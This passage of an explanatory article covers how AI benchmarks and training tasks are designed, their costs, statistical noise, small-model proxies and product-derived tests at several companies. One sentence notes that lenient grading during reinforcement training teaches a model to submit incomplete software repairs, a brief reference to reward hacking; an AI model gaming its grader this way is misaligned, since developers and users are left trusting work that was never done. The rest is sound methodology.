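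Moving away from text may be the easiest way to set a test at the edge of capability. Epoch AI's staff laid out the parts of a piece of IKEA furniture, labeled them, and asked models to find the step in the manual that first uses each part. The top models got about 40 percent right. The staff's informal trials suggested that people could do the task in well under half an hour. One person could make a test like this in a week.

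Longer tasks cost more to build, but they can give the designer a way to adjust the difficulty. In MirrorCode, which Epoch AI developed with METR, a model has to rebuild an existing program from its documentation and a working copy it can run, without seeing the source code. Designers can choose programs from ten lines long to tens of millions. Even so, they misjudged the difficulty. Tom Adamczewski, the main engineer on the project, said models could already do many of the early tasks before the benchmark came out. The hardest task that models had definitely completed was a program of about 16,000 lines, which he guessed would take an experienced engineer several weeks.

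Designers who give up easy grading can use work that people already know how to judge. At the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, official judges graded AI solutions by the same criteria they used for the students' proofs. Epoch AI suggests trying the same with law reviews, conference papers and short-story contests.

The last option is to stop relying on tasks that experts do better than models. Designers can instead use open problems or optimization tasks, where a better result is nearly always possible. PostTrainBench, for example, measures how well a model can improve other models through further training. The best score was 51.1 percent when Epoch AI wrote. Designers wouldn't need to retire the test just because a model matched a human result.

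### What hard items cost

Each item in the recipe takes more time and money than the kind of question it replaces. GIM took about 11 hours of expert work per problem, or roughly 9,000 hours in total. At an assumed $100 an hour, that is $1,100 a problem and about $900,000 for the benchmark. The prize money for Humanity's Last Exam came to only $200 per question, but that leaves out the reviewers' time and most of the contributors' effort, since many wrote questions for a chance at a prize or for co-authorship.

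Esposito and Zhang assume that costs rise ever faster with difficulty because few people can write the hardest items. They support this with data on more than 1,000 professionals from micro1, a platform for expert labor, which show that professionals whose judgment is scarce earn more. The data make rising costs plausible but don't measure how an item's cost grows with its difficulty. Esposito and Zhang also argue that companies will spend too little on good benchmarks, because a company that pays for one gets only part of the benefit when everyone can use the results.

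Burnham and Adamczewski are less worried. They expect people to pay more for benchmarks as it becomes more important to know what models can do, and Burnham suggests thinking of the budget as a percentage of AI companies' revenue. GPQA was worth the expense. Its makers had experts test one another's questions, and by Burnham's account the test lasted about two years, even as reasoning models arrived and quickly saturated some mathematics benchmarks.

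Time is a harder constraint than money, because models may master a test while its designers are still building it. Burnham recommends releasing a few of the harder items early and changing the plan if models solve them. AI also speeds up the work, and Adamczewski guesses, with great uncertainty, that it may double the pace. People still learn something new from a benchmark even if models saturate it on the day of its release.

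### Whether a hard test is a useful one

Lambert (2026) writes in *Artificial Analysis v5 and the benchmarker's dilemma*, "Hill-climbing is easy, knowing what to hill-climb is hard". A question may be hard for a model because it requires better reasoning, because the answer is obscure, or because the wording happens to cause errors. A filter that keeps every question that models fail doesn't distinguish between these causes, so the resulting test may be a collection of odd questions.

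Patel and colleagues argue that tests such as Humanity's Last Exam and GPQA become harder by asking for more obscure knowledge, so a higher score may only mean that the model knows more facts. They also criticize the abstract puzzles of ARC-AGI, because nobody has shown that doing well on them predicts practical usefulness.

Results from the Intelligence Index support them to some extent. Half of HLE-Diamond's questions test reasoning and half test knowledge. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra both scored 78 percent on the reasoning half, but only 58 and 50 percent on the knowledge half. About two thirds of the points they missed were on knowledge questions, so a team could gain most of the remaining points by teaching its model rare facts. The exam is also a poor guide to some kinds of work. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 37 percent on HLE-Diamond, 31 points behind the leader, yet it had the best score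 of any model on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests practical command-line tasks.

Burnham accepts part of the objection. He says many older benchmarks measured niches where models happened to be weak, and people still make tests out of quirks such as counting the r's in "strawberry". But he thinks the main benchmarks now cover more meaningful tasks, and that a high score at least shows that a model can do tasks like those in the test. Adamczewski finds this less reassuring. In 2020, he would have expected models that could answer half of GPQA's questions to affect the economy much more than they did. He suspects that real work over long periods may be inherently hard to benchmark.

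One reply is to choose subjects for their value first, then look for hard tasks within them. Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) chose the 11 fields in *GDPx*, including chip design, law and biology, because they expect AI to earn the most money there. They left out government, real estate and insurance. The best model scored 12 percent, so the test follows Dean's rule without consisting of trivia. But the choice of fields depends on a revenue forecast, and valuable fields contain plenty of easy work. A law firm can't tell from a 12 percent score how often the model would handle an ordinary contract correctly.

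Designers can also let the people who would use the results choose the problems. A group of mathematicians organized First Proof because AI companies were using advanced mathematics as a benchmark whether or not the problems mattered to mathematicians. *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* (Howlett, 2026) reports that in the second round, in June 2026, the best system solved six or seven of ten problems and ChatGPT-5.5 Pro solved four or five. Expert graders spent two days on the answers and still couldn't settle whether some proofs needed only minor corrections.

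A test on which models initially score 60 or 70 percent is too easy by Dean's rule, but the mathematicians learned a good deal from one. The models were good at finding obscure references and applying known techniques, including one approach that a problem's authors had considered but found too tedious to pursue. They also produced a great deal of wrong material that people had to sort through. The mathematicians would have learned less from a bare score on a harder test about whether to use the models in their own work.

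The objection that success on a test may not carry over to anything useful is weakest for open problems, because some mathematician already wants the answer to each one.

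## Tests used while a model is being trained

A company training a model needs tests long before the model could attempt an open problem. It uses them to decide which text to train on, which model design to scale up, and which checkpoint (a copy of the model saved partway through training) to keep. Training a full-size model for every option would cost too much, so developers compare the options on small trial models.

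The trial models can be very small. *Olmo 3* (2025), the Allen Institute for AI's report on its open models, describes using trial models with 30 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to choose a mix of training text for a model with 32 billion. The researchers gave each trial model a different mix, fitted a formula that predicts test results from the mix, and searched for the mix with the best predicted average. By the usual estimate of training compute (six times the parameters times the tokens), one trial run took about a two-millionth of the compute of the full run. The researchers' rule of thumb was five trial models for each category of text, so 24 web topics would need 120 models, which together would still use less than a ten-thousandth of the full run's compute.

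A test suited to the finished model is far too hard for comparing trial models. Suppose the finished model will pass half of 1,000 equally difficult items, and a trial model is 5 units of ability weaker. A second trial model, trained on better text, is half a unit stronger than the first. Under the one-parameter formula, the two trial models would pass about 7 and 11 items, a difference of about one standard error. On 1,000 items matched to the weaker trial model, they would pass about 500 and 622, a difference of more than five standard errors.

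Whether a question is near the edge of what a model can do depends on the model as much as on the question. The same question can be too hard for a trial model, informative halfway through the full training run and too easy by the end, so developers need several tests ranging from easy to hard.

### How often small models pick the better data

*DataDecide* (Magnusson, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) measured how well small models predict which training text is best for a larger one. The researchers trained models on 25 corpora (collections of training text), in 14 sizes from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, with three random starting points for each combination. They ranked the corpora by the billion-parameter models' average accuracy on ten multiple-choice benchmarks and treated that ranking as correct. They then calculated the share of the 300 possible pairs of corpora that a smaller model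 put in the same order. They call this share decision accuracy, and guessing would give 50 percent.

Models with 150 million parameters got about 80 percent of the pairs right. Each model trained on 100 tokens per parameter, so compute grows with the square of the model's size. A 150-million-parameter run takes roughly 2 percent of the compute of a full run, so trying all 25 corpora at that size takes about half the compute of one full run.

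The benchmarks differed greatly in how much compute they needed to give reliable rankings. ARC Easy, a set of school science questions, needed a hundred-thousandth of the full compute. HellaSwag, which asks for the best ending to a passage, was of little use until the trial models passed a certain size. BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, gave rankings hardly better than guesses until the researchers used partly trained copies of the billion-parameter models.

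Magnusson and colleagues also tried fitting a curve to results from several model sizes and extrapolating it. In principle, this can detect when a corpus that does worse than another at small sizes does better at larger ones, which a ranking at one size always misses. But none of the eight versions they tried led to better decisions for the same compute than ranking at one size.

A trial model can order four in five pairs of corpora correctly and still pick a poor one. *Ninety-Six Percent Correct* (Viola, 2026) reanalyzed the results and found that the best corpus beat the worst by 7.6 points on average. A trial model that put the worst corpus first but ranked the others perfectly would misorder only 24 of the 300 pairs. Its decision accuracy would be 92 percent, higher than any of the 13 smaller sizes achieved. The actual losses were smaller than in this worst case, but only 4 of the 13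 sizes picked a corpus within one point of the best. A developer would do well to shortlist corpora with small models, then compare the leading few at a larger size.

A better test can't fix every mistake, because the results also depend on the training settings. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, trained a 125-million-parameter model on two versions of a web corpus, one with stricter removal of duplicates. At one learning rate (the size of the adjustments made in training), the original version gave better results in predicting text and on five benchmarks. At a slightly higher rate, the stricter version did better.

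Companies usually tune these settings to their chosen corpus, but DataDecide set them by a formula based on model size, so its figure of 80 percent may be too optimistic for a company that tunes. Wang and colleagues recommend training the trial models at a learning rate at least 30 times lower than usual. At that rate, the small models' ranking of 23 data recipes had a correlation above 0.95 with the ranking from tuned billion-parameter models. Both rankings were based on the models' error in predicting text, however, and may not hold for a particular benchmark.

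### Signal and noise

Why do some benchmarks support better decisions than others? Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Signal and Noise*, explain much of the difference with two quantities:

signal = (highest score − lowest score) / average score

noise = standard deviation of one model's last few checkpoints / their average score

The signal is the spread in scores among models trained with similar compute, and the noise is how much a single model's score varies near the end of its training. Each is divided by an average score. Suppose 25 trial models score between 30 and 36 percent, and a typical model's score has a standard deviation of 0.5 points over its last five checkpoints. If the two averages are the same, they cancel, and the ratio of signal to noise is 6/0.5, or 12.

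The researchers applied this to the DataDecide models. Neither signal nor noise alone predicted decision accuracy well, but their ratio explained 63 percent of the variation between benchmarks. HellaSwag has little noise, but the models' scores on it are close together. The scores are further apart on ARC Challenge, a harder set of science questions, but each model's score fluctuates.

Dropping the worst parts of a benchmark can raise the ratio. Using only 16 of MMLU's 57 subjects improved decision accuracy by 2.6 percentage points, even though it left fewer questions. Some of that gain may be luck, since the researchers tried subsets of many sizes. They also suggest that a low ratio can point to faulty questions, because 10 of the 20 subjects with the most errors were among the 20 with the lowest ratios. This is weak evidence, since about 7 would overlap by chance.

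A bigger gain came from replacing pass-or-fail scores with the probability of the correct answer, adjusted for its length. The table gives the signal-to-noise ratio for billion-parameter models and the decision accuracy of 150-million-parameter models:

| Benchmark | Ratio, usual score | Ratio, probability | Decision accuracy, usual score | Decision accuracy, probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (contest mathematics) | 1.9 | 88.6 | 51 percent | 90 percent |
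| GSM8K (schoolroom mathematics) | 1.2 | 7.0 | 46 percent | 77 percent |
| HumanEval (short programs) | 6.1 | 25.1 | 74 percent | 96 percent |
| HellaSwag (endings of passages) | 11.8 | 14.9 | 74 percent | 95 percent |
| MMLU (academic subjects) | 9.8 | 35.9 | 89 percent | 92 percent |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 21.0 | 64.6 | 93 percent | 93 percent |

The improvement is largest on tests where the small models can hardly solve any problems, and there is none on ARC Easy, which was already at about the right difficulty for them.

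The mathematics rows are less impressive than they look because Heineman and colleagues calculate decision accuracy using the same kind of score for small and large models. The 90 percent for MATH is how often small models predict which large model will give the correct solution a higher probability, not which will solve more problems. DataDecide tested whether small models' probabilities predict large models' accuracy, which is harder. The predictions were right about 80 percent of the time on HumanEval and another programming test, but were close to guessing on two mathematics tests. Those tests became predictable only when the researchers judged the large models by probability too.

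Magnusson and colleagues also found that as trial models approach full size, ordinary accuracy tends to replace probability scores as the better choice. On some benchmarks, decisions based on probability scores get worse. A developer should therefore expect to change the scoring rule as well as the items as models grow.

### Reading an expert's solution

A more recent method works even on problems the model can't solve. In *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026) take a problem and a solution written by an expert or a stronger model, then measure how well the model being tested predicts each token of the solution from the text before it. One of their 80 measures is how often the correct token is among the model's five most likely predictions, with extra weight on common tokens.

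On the DataDecide corpora, this measure ordered more than 85 percent of the pairs correctly using models of 4 million parameters and about a hundred-thousandth of the full compute. Ranking the corpora by benchmark accuracy needed roughly 10,000 times as much compute to do equally well. However, the researchers appear to have picked the best of their 80 measures after seeing how well each matched the correct ranking. A developer starting on new corpora would have to choose a measure in advance and would probably do somewhat worse. The researchers also found that no single measure was best in every setting.

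They also used checkpoints from the first 80,000 training steps of a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model to predict its accuracy on ten benchmarks at 1.4 million steps. The average error was 2.4 points, compared with 5.5 for a forecast based on compute and 5.9 for one based on the model's error in predicting ordinary text. The new method was the most accurate on only five of the ten benchmarks, and they tested it on a single training run. Still, an early forecast could let a company stop a run that is going badly.

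### One suite for trial models and another for the full run

Olmo 3 applies these ideas in two test suites, Base Easy for small trial models and Base Main for the main training run. Base Easy takes tasks from Base Main that have reference answers, without making the questions easier, and scores the probability a model assigns to those answers. This lets developers see progress in models that are still too weak to pass the tasks.

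The developers decided which tests to use at each stage by looking at results from models whose training compute ranged from 10^18 to 10^25 operations. They also measured the noise in each test using the last 50 checkpoints of an earlier model. They dropped BoolQ because models kept switching between mostly answering yes and mostly answering no. They kept CruxEval, which asks models to predict the inputs and outputs of short programs, but left it out of the average because its noise would have obscured the other results.

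The finished 32-billion-parameter model's scores on Base Main ranged from 2.0 percent on a set of programming problems to 98.2 percent on a multiple-choice reading test. The averages for the five groups of tests ran from 39.7 percent for programming to 85.6 percent for non-scientific multiple-choice questions, all above Dean's range for a new benchmark. Averages that high are reasonable for a suite used to compare versions of a model during one training run, and *Olmo 3* reports that the tests still had room for higher scores.

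In a second team's results, scores on the suite rose between stages of training. *ArchSpace* (2026) tested two model designs on Base Main, without the programming tasks, before and after mid-training, a shorter stage on more carefully chosen data. One design's score rose from 27.9 to 46.3 percent and the other's from 26.2 to 40.5 percent. Some of each rise may come from the test conditions, since the limit on input length also increased from about 8,000 to 64,000 tokens. The results don't show that the first design is better, because its model used more compute and the team had tuned the training recipe for it.

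If developers use the same tests to make hundreds of decisions, they may end up with a model that does well on those tests and little else. Olmo 3's developers therefore set aside four benchmarks until they had finished the model, which meets the strict definition of a held-out test. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) describes the same precaution for the previous generation, with 4 of 11 tasks held out.

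Comparing the two generations' 32-billion-parameter models gives a check on overfitting:

| Ability | Kind of test | OLMo 2 | Olmo 3 | Log-odds gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Development | 20.5 percent | 39.7 percent | 0.94 |
| Programming | Held-out | 8.2 percent | 21.8 percent | 1.14 |
| Mathematics | Development | 53.9 percent | 61.9 percent | 0.33 |
| Mathematics | Held-out | 22.0 percent | 29.6 percent | 0.40 |

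The gains on the held-out tests are smaller in points than the gains on the tests the developers were watching, but slightly larger in log-odds. This is fairly good evidence that the developers improved the model's programming and mathematics in general, rather than merely fitting it to the tests they watched.

### Which checkpoint to keep

Score differences between checkpoints from one training run are often small enough to be noise. Heineman and colleagues found that a billion-parameter model's scores on ARC Challenge spanned 1.7 points across its last 30 checkpoints. If those differences are all noise, the highest-scoring checkpoint will look nearly a point better than a typical one without being any better.

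Averaging neighboring checkpoints makes comparisons between models more reliable. When the researchers averaged the final checkpoints of both the small and the large models, decision accuracy on the average of all 30 benchmarks rose from 68.9 to 71.3 percent. A moving average also made it easier to tell partway through training which of two models would finish ahead. Developers usually save these checkpoints anyway, so the only extra work is testing them.

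Testing can take considerable time for reasoning models, which write long answers. In one stage of Olmo 3's later training, the developers spent 36 hours trying four learning rates in parallel, then about 12 hours testing, merging and confirming checkpoints. A test suite used during training has to be quick as well as informative. It also needs items across the whole range in which the checkpoints differ, to avoid the coverage gaps that Sun and colleagues describe.

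### Tasks that teach the model

Similar arithmetic applies when the tasks themselves train the model. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and a program rewards the attempts that succeed. A common version, called group-relative policy optimization, has the model try each task several times and compares the attempts with one another. *Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026) gives the rule:

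advantage = (reward − group's average reward) / group's standard deviation

Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and attempts with a negative one less likely. Suppose one attempt in eight passes and gets a reward of 1, and the other seven get 0. The passing attempt has an advantage of about +2.5, and each failure has about −0.35. If all eight pass or all eight fail, every reward equals the average, so every advantage is zero. As *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) points out, the model then learns nothing from the group, even though the developer spent compute on all eight attempts.

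If the attempts are independent and the model's pass rate on the task is p, the chance of a mixed group is:

1 − p⁸ − (1 − p)⁸

| Pass rate on the task | Chance that eight attempts give a mixed result | Information from one test attempt, as a share of the maximum |
|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | 8 percent | 4 percent |
| 5 percent | 34 percent | 19 percent |
| 10 percent | 57 percent | 36 percent |
| 20 percent | 83 percent | 64 percent |
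| 50 percent | 99 percent | 100 percent |
| 90 percent | 57 percent | 36 percent |
| 99 percent | 8 percent | 4 percent |

With two attempts, the chance of a mixed result is 2p(1 − p), twice the Fisher information in one attempt. With eight attempts, the curve is flatter in the middle, so a training task's success rate can be further from 50 percent than a test item's before the task loses much of its value. In Dean's range of 10 to 30 percent, eight attempts would give mixed results 57 to 94 percent of the time.

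*ThinkPrior* (2026) uses this formula to argue for choosing tasks with intermediate pass rates. It also proves that every mixed group has the same total squared advantage, whether one attempt passed or four did. By this measure, the model learns from a hard task less often than from a medium one, but learns no less from each mixed group. However, a rare success gets slightly too little credit, because the group's average is higher than the true pass rate. If the true rate is 1 percent, any group of eight with a success has an observed rate of at least 12.5 percent.

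A task's value also changes as the model learns. *Momentum for Reasoning* (2026) reports that uniform groups become more common during training, because the model starts to pass the easy tasks every time and keeps failing the hard ones. A developer who picked tasks by their pass rates at the start would have to keep measuring those rates and adding new tasks.

The formula shows only how often a task gives the model something to learn from, not whether training on tasks chosen this way makes a model more capable.

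Good training tasks and good test items have similar pass rates, but developers have to treat them differently. Choosing items by one model's pass rate distorts a benchmark's comparisons with other models, though it is harmless in training. A test item that the model always passes can move to a regression suite, but the same item wastes compute in group-relative training. Once a developer has trained on an item, that item can't be used as a held-out test.

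Faulty grading also does more harm in training than in a benchmark. Accepting an incomplete software repair makes a benchmark score slightly too high, but in training it teaches the model to hand in incomplete repairs.

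## Tests built from a company's own products and needs

A company with a product in use can build tests from the tasks its model gets wrong. In The Transcript Desk's *Gemini co-leads on project origins and what's next*, Jeff Dean says it was obvious from the start that Google would learn what was and wasn't working from a widely used model, as it had for years from users' behavior in Search. In the same conversation, Logan Kilpatrick of Google DeepMind warns that a team that works in isolation and focuses only on benchmark scores ends up optimizing for the benchmarks. Tests built from a product reduce this risk but don't remove it, because a team can optimize for them too.

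### From a failed request to a new release

Suppose the spreadsheet company now sells its repair tool, and users complain that it damages files with linked sheets. Anthropic's guide recommends collecting 20 to 50 such cases from the bug tracker and support queue, starting with those that affect users most. A small set is enough at first because early changes tend to have large effects. On 40 items, a rise in the score from 15 to 45 percent is about 3.1 standard errors, but a rise from 15 to 25 percent is only 1.1, so the company will need more items as its improvements get smaller.

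The company then turns each complaint into an item with a clear instruction, a grader and a reference solution to prove that an answer can pass. An item meets Anthropic's standard if two experts would independently agree on whether an answer passes. Anthropic's guide also recommends including cases where the model should not do what is being tested. When Anthropic tested web search in Claude, it used some questions that the model should look up, such as the weather, and others that it should answer from memory, such as who founded Apple. With only the first kind, a model that searched for everything would have got full marks.

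Next, the company keeps the items out of the training data and runs them on its current model and on new checkpoints. Every item comes from a failure, but the current model will pass some of them on a second try, so its score on that second try is the fair baseline for judging the new checkpoints.

Developers should read the transcripts before changing the model. In Anthropic's experience, a task that a leading model fails 100 times out of 100 is usually broken. Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42 percent on CORE-Bench, which tests whether a model can reproduce published research. The grading rejected "96.12" because the expected answer was "96.124991…", and some of the instructions were ambiguous. After Anthropic fixed these faults and put less restrictive software around the model, it scored 95 percent. With no change to the model, the score rose by 3.3 in log-odds, or about ten months of progress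 at the pace seen on SWE-Bench Pro.

If the failures are real, the company has to find their cause. Dean told Latent Space that Google asks whether a model needs more specialized training data or a change in its architecture. The spreadsheet company might find that its model was trained on few files with linked sheets, in which case more examples should help. If the files are too long for the model to process at once, more examples probably won't help. The company can compare the options cheaply with small trial models.

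The company then reruns the new items and its regression tests. If the results are good, it can give the new version to some users while others keep the old one. According to Anthropic's guide, this comparison measures what users actually achieve, but it takes days or weeks and needs enough traffic. The company starts the next round when new complaints come in.

When a language model grades a test, a change in the grader can look like a change in the model being tested. Suppose a grader rejects 10 percent of good answers and accepts 5 percent of bad ones. A model that truly succeeds 15 percent of the time gets a score of about 18 percent. If an updated grader accepts 10 percent of bad answers, the score rises to 22 percent. For a model that truly succeeds 85 percent of the time, the same update adds less than a point, because there are fewer bad answers to accept. A test with a low starting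 score therefore needs an especially strict grader. Anthropic recommends checking such graders against human experts, and a company can also regrade old answers with the new grader to see how much the scores change.

### Long context at Google

Dean's main example of a test that became too easy is "needle in a haystack", the usual test of long context, which is a model's ability to use a large amount of text or video at once. A tester hides one fact in a long text and asks the model to find it. Dean said models had saturated this test for texts of up to about 128,000 tokens. Google was aiming for one or two million tokens, enough for a thousand pages of text or several hours of video.

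He wanted tests with several hidden facts, or realistic tasks that require the model to answer from a large body of material. Adding facts makes the test harder even though each search is no harder, because small error rates compound. Realistic tasks also require the model to decide which passages matter and combine them, which is closer to what users want. But when a model fails a realistic task, it is harder to tell which skill it lacks.

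One of the interviewers, Shawn Wang, pointed out that a benchmark can lead a team to make a design change that helps in the short term but that it later has to undo. Dean replied that he prefers to decide which ability he wants, not which solution will provide it. In his example, a model would seem to take in trillions of tokens, so that it could consult the whole internet while answering. The computation needed by the existing method grows with the square of the input's length, so going from a million tokens to a trillion would multiply it by a trillion. A team that perfected this method on million-token tests would get better scores without getting much closer to handling trillions of tokens.

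Wang also asked whether a benchmark had ever inspired a change in architecture. Dean pointed to the long-context ability introduced with Gemini 1.5, but he didn't connect it to a particular test. The interview is good evidence of how Google thinks about its internal tests, but it only weakly supports the idea that they lead to better designs.

### A Google draft on Search and Gemini 3

Google staff discussed the risk of over-optimizing in *Search GenAI <> Gemini v3* (2024), a draft planning document dated August 26 about what Search wanted from the third generation of Gemini. The US Justice Department released a redacted copy as an exhibit in its antitrust case over Google Search. The draft suggests that a small model dedicated to Search could train on extra data, such as records of search sessions and documents with anonymized queries attached. One commenter thought the queries could help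 a lot because a related set had raised scores on MMLU.

Several comments are about tests of pretraining quality. Pretraining is the first and longest stage of training. After it, a model mostly continues text, so a team can't try it out as a search assistant and needs another way to predict how the finished product will perform. One of the tests seems to have used perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts a text.

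A reviewer asked whether the tests were reliable and tracked later results, since the team would "aggressively hillclimb and over-optimize for the target evals". Another gave a qualified yes, saying the tests improved on the previous ones, which used ROUGE, a measure of how much an answer's wording overlaps with a reference answer. This reviewer also listed further work, including new reference answers, new metrics, and a trial of the tests on an updated smaller model that had gone through later training. Another commenter was enthusiastic about repeating the whole process every week.

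New reference answers can make the grades more accurate, but the scores may still not predict how the product will do. To check, a team has to take several versions of a model through the later stages of training and compare their early scores with their final results. The trial on the smaller model would be a start, but a few versions aren't enough. With six, an observed correlation of 0.8 is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about zero to 0.98.

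The correlation can also weaken once a team starts using the test to make decisions. Suppose a test represents a tenth of users' requests, and a change to the model raises success on those requests by 10 points but lowers it by 2 points on the rest. The test score rises, but success over all requests falls by 0.8 points. A team that looks only at the test will keep the change. A second set of items, drawn from all requests and used only occasionally, would reveal the loss if the set had enough items to detect a 0.8-point drop.

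The draft shows that people at Google saw the problem, but not which tests the company finally used or whether it over-optimized for them.

### When users ask for harder things

Alessio Fanelli, the other Latent Space interviewer, suggested that within two generations Google's cheaper Flash models would be able to do almost everything most people ask for. Dean said this would be true only if people kept asking for the same things, but in his experience they ask for more as models improve.

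This makes success rates in live use hard to interpret. If a model gains one unit of ability and its users' requests become one unit harder, the one-parameter formula gives the same pass rate as before, so the live success rate would not show the improvement. A fixed set of last year's requests would show all of it, but is a worse measure of how well the model handles what people want now. A company that updates its test should therefore run at least one model on both the old and the new items to link the two sets of scores.

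OpenAI's figures on its own research work have no fixed items at all. The company estimates how often its agents complete, without human help, the tasks that researchers give them. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the results from a November report:

| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 | Log-odds gain |
|---|---|---|---|
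| 2 to 4 hours | 23 percent | 46 percent | 1.05 |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13 percent | 35 percent | 1.28 |

The two rates rose by nearly the same number of points, but the gain on longer tasks is larger in log-odds. It is unclear how much of either gain came from better agents. OpenAI cautioned that researchers may have changed what they assign, and The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) notes that researchers may have learned to choose more suitable tasks.

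Such a change can have a large effect, because success varies so much between kinds of work. OpenAI estimated that from August to mid-October, agents succeeded 79 percent of the time at monitoring training runs and 25 percent at writing code for running finished models. Suppose researchers gave agents only these two kinds of task. If monitoring grew from 20 to 50 percent of the tasks, the overall success rate would rise from 36 to 52 percent even if the agents didn't improve. Comparing tasks of similar length reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, since a three-hour monitoring job may be much easier for an agent than three hours of coding. The figures could also understate the improvement if researchers responded to better agents by giving them harder work, as Dean did.

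The grading adds more uncertainty. *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI's earlier report from September, explains that an AI agent judged whether each task had succeeded, and that the results left out tasks with an uncertain outcome. If 35 of 100 tasks succeeded, 41 failed and 24 were unclear, the reported success rate would be 46 percent, but the true rate could be anywhere from 35 to 59 percent. OpenAI updated its method for the November comparison, so this range illustrates the problem and isn't an estimate of the error.

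The September report also found that more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had needed at least one human intervention. The November figures count only tasks that agents completed without intervention. Combining the two sets of results into one series would mix different definitions of success.

OpenAI could test whether the agents have improved, or people have just become better at delegating to them, by saving a sample of tasks, with the code and data as they stood at the time, and giving it to each new model. This would be an ordinary benchmark, with the usual risk that the items become too easy. The live figures would still be useful for finding weak points, such as the 25 percent for code that runs finished models, but they are less useful for judging overall research ability. An agent can complete an assigned task without having chosen a worthwhile one, and according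 to The Rundown AI, researchers whom OpenAI interviewed still criticized the agents' judgment and complained of "AI slop".

### OpenAI's Production Benchmarks

OpenAI also uses conversations from its products to test safety. Its system cards, the documents it publishes about new models, report how often a model avoids producing content that the company doesn't allow. According to the GPT-5 card, recent models were nearly perfect on the older standard test, so OpenAI thought it "no longer provides a useful signal of incremental changes". The company built a harder set, the Production Benchmarks, and planned to stop publishing results from the old one. OpenAI could still use the old test internally to check that new models don't do worse than earlier ones.

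The GPT-5 card calls the new set's conversations "representative of production data", while OpenAI's later card for GPT-5.4 Thinking calls them representative of "challenging examples from production data". Readers of the first description might take the failure rate on the test for the failure rate in ordinary use, but the second makes clear that it isn't.

The two rates can differ greatly. Suppose one conversation in 100 is challenging, and the model fails 20 percent of those and 0.1 percent of the rest. It would fail 20 percent of a test made only of challenging conversations, but only about 0.3 percent of all conversations, a rate about 67 times lower.

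Challenging conversations are still much better than random ones for telling whether a model has become safer. If a new model halves the failure rate on both, failures in 1,000 challenging conversations fall from about 200 to 100, far more than chance would explain. In 1,000 random conversations, they fall from about three to one or two, which could easily be chance. To learn how often users encounter failures, OpenAI would have to grade a large random sample.

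According to OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5 Instant, the scores listed for earlier models come from the latest versions of those models and may differ slightly from the scores published at launch. Readers comparing two models should therefore use scores from a single card where they can.

### Cursor's private coding test

Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, has published more than most companies about how it builds its internal test. In *How we compare model quality in Cursor*, Jain argues that public coding benchmarks focus on fixing bugs or solving puzzles, and have the kinds of faults and leaks that OpenAI found in SWE-bench Verified. On some of these benchmarks, Anthropic's small Haiku model matches or beats GPT-5.

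Cursor's test, CursorBench, uses real work sessions by the company's engineers. A tool called Cursor Blame traces finished code back to the request that produced it, which gives the designers both a task and a working solution. The task descriptions are deliberately short and vague, like the instructions developers give, so Cursor uses AI agents to grade the answers. Cursor replaces items every few months. Between the first version and the third, the typical task roughly doubled in both lines of code and number of files.

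This method avoids impossible items, since each task led to code that somebody kept. It presumably also leaves out requests that engineers abandoned because the agent did so badly, which a cycle based on complaints would collect. Cursor's engineers may also work differently from its customers. The items are therefore relevant to the product but not a random sample of how people use it.

The scores are well above Dean's range, but that matters little to a company choosing a model. On Cursor's leaderboard for CursorBench 4.1, Gemini 4 Neon has the best score, 65.4 percent, at an average cost of $10.67 per task. Claude Fable 5.2 on its highest setting scores 61.3 percent and costs $48.11. Many customers might reasonably prefer a lower setting of Gemini 4 Neon, which scores 57.7 percent and costs $3.07.

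Cursor also runs controlled experiments on live traffic, because an answer can satisfy a grader and still feel worse to a developer. In one, it removed the tool that searches code by meaning and found that the tool mattered most for questions about large bodies of code. Jain reports that CursorBench rankings match live results more closely than public benchmarks do. This is the kind of check Google's reviewer was asking about, although a comparison of rankings doesn't show that each gain in the score helps users.

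Reading transcripts can reveal progress that a pass-or-fail score misses. Anthropic's *Working at the frontier*, a promotional article about Cursor, describes an attempt to have a model land a simulated rocket on the moon. Claude Fable 5's first rocket only reached orbit and came back, which looked like the same failure as an earlier model's. But the transcript showed that Fable had planned it as a test flight to collect data. Fable landed on the moon a few attempts later.

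### What outsiders can check

Secrecy helps keep test items out of other companies' training data, but it also prevents outsiders from finding faulty items or lenient grading. *When You Measure a Model's Coding Ability, What Are You Actually Measuring?* (2026) says that users of the forum Hacker News asked where they could find out what CursorBench measures and how. The news site WinBuzzer objected that Cursor had combined the scores of several models, which hid each model's result.

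Cursor's leaderboard now lists models separately, with their costs, which resolves the second complaint. The first still applies, because readers can't inspect the tasks. Epoch AI also publishes CursorBench scores, but it takes them from Cursor's leaderboard, so they aren't an independent check.

Cursor also has a commercial interest in the results, because it develops its own model, Composer, and scores it on CursorBench. Composer may have an advantage there if Cursor trained it on similar work. But Composer has also done well on an outside test. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that on a coding index run by Artificial Analysis, Composer 2.5 beat Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 when those models used lower reasoning settings.

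Cognition, which makes a coding agent called Devin, tries to combine experience from its product with tasks from public projects. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) explains that models working in Devin still struggle to infer what users want, respect constraints that nobody stated, and foresee the long-term effects of their changes. The benchmark looks for these weaknesses in tasks from open-source software, and the people who maintain such software write the grading criteria. An answer that breaks an essential criterion gets zero. In the October 2026 version, the reference solutions change 89 percent more lines of code than in the previous version, and scores fell sharply:

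| Model | FrontierCode 1.1 | FrontierCode 2.0 | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6 percent | 45.5 percent | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3 percent | 42.8 percent | 10.5 |
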